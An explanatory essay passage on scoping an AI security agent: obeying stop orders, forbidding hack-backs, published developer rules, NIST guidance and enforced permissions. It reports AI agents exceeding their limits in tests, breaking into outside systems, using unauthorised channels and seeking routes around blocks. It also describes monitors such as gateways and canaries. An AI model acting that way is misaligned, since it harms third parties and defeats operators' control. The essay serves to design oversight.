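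The agent is not allowed to treat the stop order's timing as evidence of forgery, even though it looks suspicious because an intruder would want the agent to stop now. Otherwise, the agent could ignore stop orders whenever they mattered most. The administrator may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that the "attack" is a test the company has paid for. If the order had been unsigned, the agent would have forwarded it to the administrators and kept working.

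If the agent was right, the company loses 16 percentage points of safety that night. It accepts this loss to be sure of stopping the agent on the nights when the agent is wrong.

### Hacking back

During the first incident, the agent traces the intruder's commands to a server that belongs to a dental practice in another country. It could try to break into that server and shut it down (known as hacking back), but Clause 4 forbids this.

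One reason to rule out counterattacks is that intruders commonly work through computers they have already taken over. A counterattack may destroy the records of another victim, such as a dentist, while the intruder moves to another machine. In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's test agents were behind it. A system that counterattacked automatically would have had to choose its target with no better information.

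Hacking back also removes the only firm limit on where the agent may act. Any computer could be part of the next attack, so an agent allowed to defend its network by acting outside it has a reason to probe them all. If the dentist's security agent had the same permission, it would detect a break-in and strike back, and two defensive agents would be attacking each other.

Breaking into an attacker's system in retaliation is usually a crime too. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids unauthorised access to other people's computers. It exempts the authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims who retaliate. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have given companies a limited right to enter an attacker's system, but neither passed. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no exception for retaliation either.

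The best argument for hacking back is that police are slow and often can't reach a server abroad. But governments can act through the courts. In 2021 the FBI got a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States. A judge, rather than a frightened victim, decided whether the evidence was good enough. The agent can help by preserving evidence, which the security officer can pass to the police and the dentist.

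### What the published rules leave to the company

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The revision kept the scope rule. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model must never exceed the agreed limits, even when doing so would serve the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says the new version also includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

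Another change weakens a default that matters for guards. Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* notes that the rule about controlling side effects moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Zvi regrets this, though he also cites an AI model's assessment that it makes little practical difference. Either way, a company should put such limits in its own mandate, as clause 5 does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

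Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement. Its few absolute prohibitions limit what Claude may do but don't make it responsible for stopping others from doing the same things, which keeps them from becoming open-ended protective mandates. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it has no mandate to prevent every such attack by any means. The constitution also asks Claude to express disagreement openly rather than undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it.

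The six agencies are more cautious than either developer. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and suspending accounts and disconnecting machines hardly fit that description. A company that followed this advice strictly would have its agent send warnings and have people handle the rest of clause 5. The agencies do allow operators to increase an agent's autonomy gradually as they learn its limits, so the company could start with 5(a) and add 5(b) later.

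In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for agents that act without authorisation. They mainly address organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.)

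Whether an action was uninstructed depends on the instruction. If an agent with the mandate "protect this network" locks out every administrator, the company may call that an incident, but the agent arguably did what it was told. Under the model mandate, the same lockout clearly breaks clause 5. The guide's definition covers implicit limits, but an investigator has to reconstruct those afterwards.

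The definition excludes actions that an intruder causes by feeding the agent malicious instructions. The Mitiga executive criticises this omission, which matters particularly for a security agent that constantly reads hostile material. A company should record these cases too, because a lockout does the same damage whoever caused it.

### Why the written mandate is not enough

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited shared infrastructure, communicated through unauthorised channels, reached several outside systems and looked for another route when something blocked them.

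The same article describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations during security tests. In some of the incidents at the two companies, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. A written perimeter could not have helped there, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings.

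According to the Mitiga executive, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. His own count is above 80. Neither figure shows how often agents leave their scope, because nobody has published the number of runs without an incident, and companies often test models with weakened safeguards. Both TechRadar authors work for firms that sell security products. But the cases show that capable agents sometimes cross limits, and even rare violations matter because a guard makes so many decisions. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month and obeys its mandate in 99.9 per cent of them breaks it about ten times.

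Enforced permissions block many of those violations. If the agent's credentials open only the machines in the register, it can't use them to enter the dentist's server, whatever it concludes about its mandate. The October guide recommends preparing "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It advises operators to give agents the least access they need and to route their traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide also suggests placing "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't.

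| Part of the mandate | How the company can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Perimeter and tools (clause 4) | Credentials and network gateways that work only for listed systems |
| Numbers and time limits (clause 5) | A separate program that carries out suspensions, counts them and reverses them on time |
| Human approval (clause 5) | The same program refuses anything wider without a signed approval |
| Stop orders and expiry (clauses 8 and 10) | The console withdraws the agent's credentials |
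| Threats, tolerated risk and honest reports (clauses 2, 3 and 6) | Only people who review the logs can check these |

Withdrawing an agent's credentials is more reliable than disconnecting the computer it runs on. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it may have access to many connected services.

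The last row of the table shows why the written mandate is worth keeping. A permission system can limit the agent to five disconnected machines, but it can't check whether those five were a sensible choice. Permissions also fail when someone misconfigures them, as happened with the open routes to the internet. An agent that follows its mandate may then report the gap instead of using it.

### Fast attackers

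The main objection to these limits is that they help attackers, who act without asking for approval. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* concludes that defenders will be "forced to respond at that same speed".

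This is a good argument against requiring approval for every step, but the model mandate doesn't require that. The company has already approved the measures in 5(b), so the agent can take them within seconds. If the agent takes one by mistake, the harm is small because people can reverse it.

Suppose malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes, and each machine takes four hours to rebuild. If the agent waits half an hour for approval, one infected machine becomes 64, and rebuilding the extra 63 takes 252 hours of work. Disconnecting the first machine at once prevents this, and a false alarm interrupts one employee's work for half an hour. Given these numbers, the agent should disconnect a machine without waiting for approval even if only about one alarm in 500 is real.

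Disconnecting the machine would stop the software at least as quickly as wiping it, and wiping it after a false alarm could permanently destroy the employee's files. A fast response therefore rarely has to be irreversible, at least on an ordinary office network. The argument is weaker where disconnection itself is dangerous, as in a hospital. Disconnection also comes too late to stop a thief who copies the database in the first ninety seconds, so the company needs defences that work before an alarm, such as encryption or an hourly limit on how much data any account can copy.

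After each attack that the agent could not stop within its limits, somebody will propose raising them. The proposal may be right, but false alarms in which a few employees lose half an hour each will seldom prompt an equally forceful demand to lower the limits. The 90-day review should therefore count the measures that turned out to be unnecessary as well as the attacks that got through.
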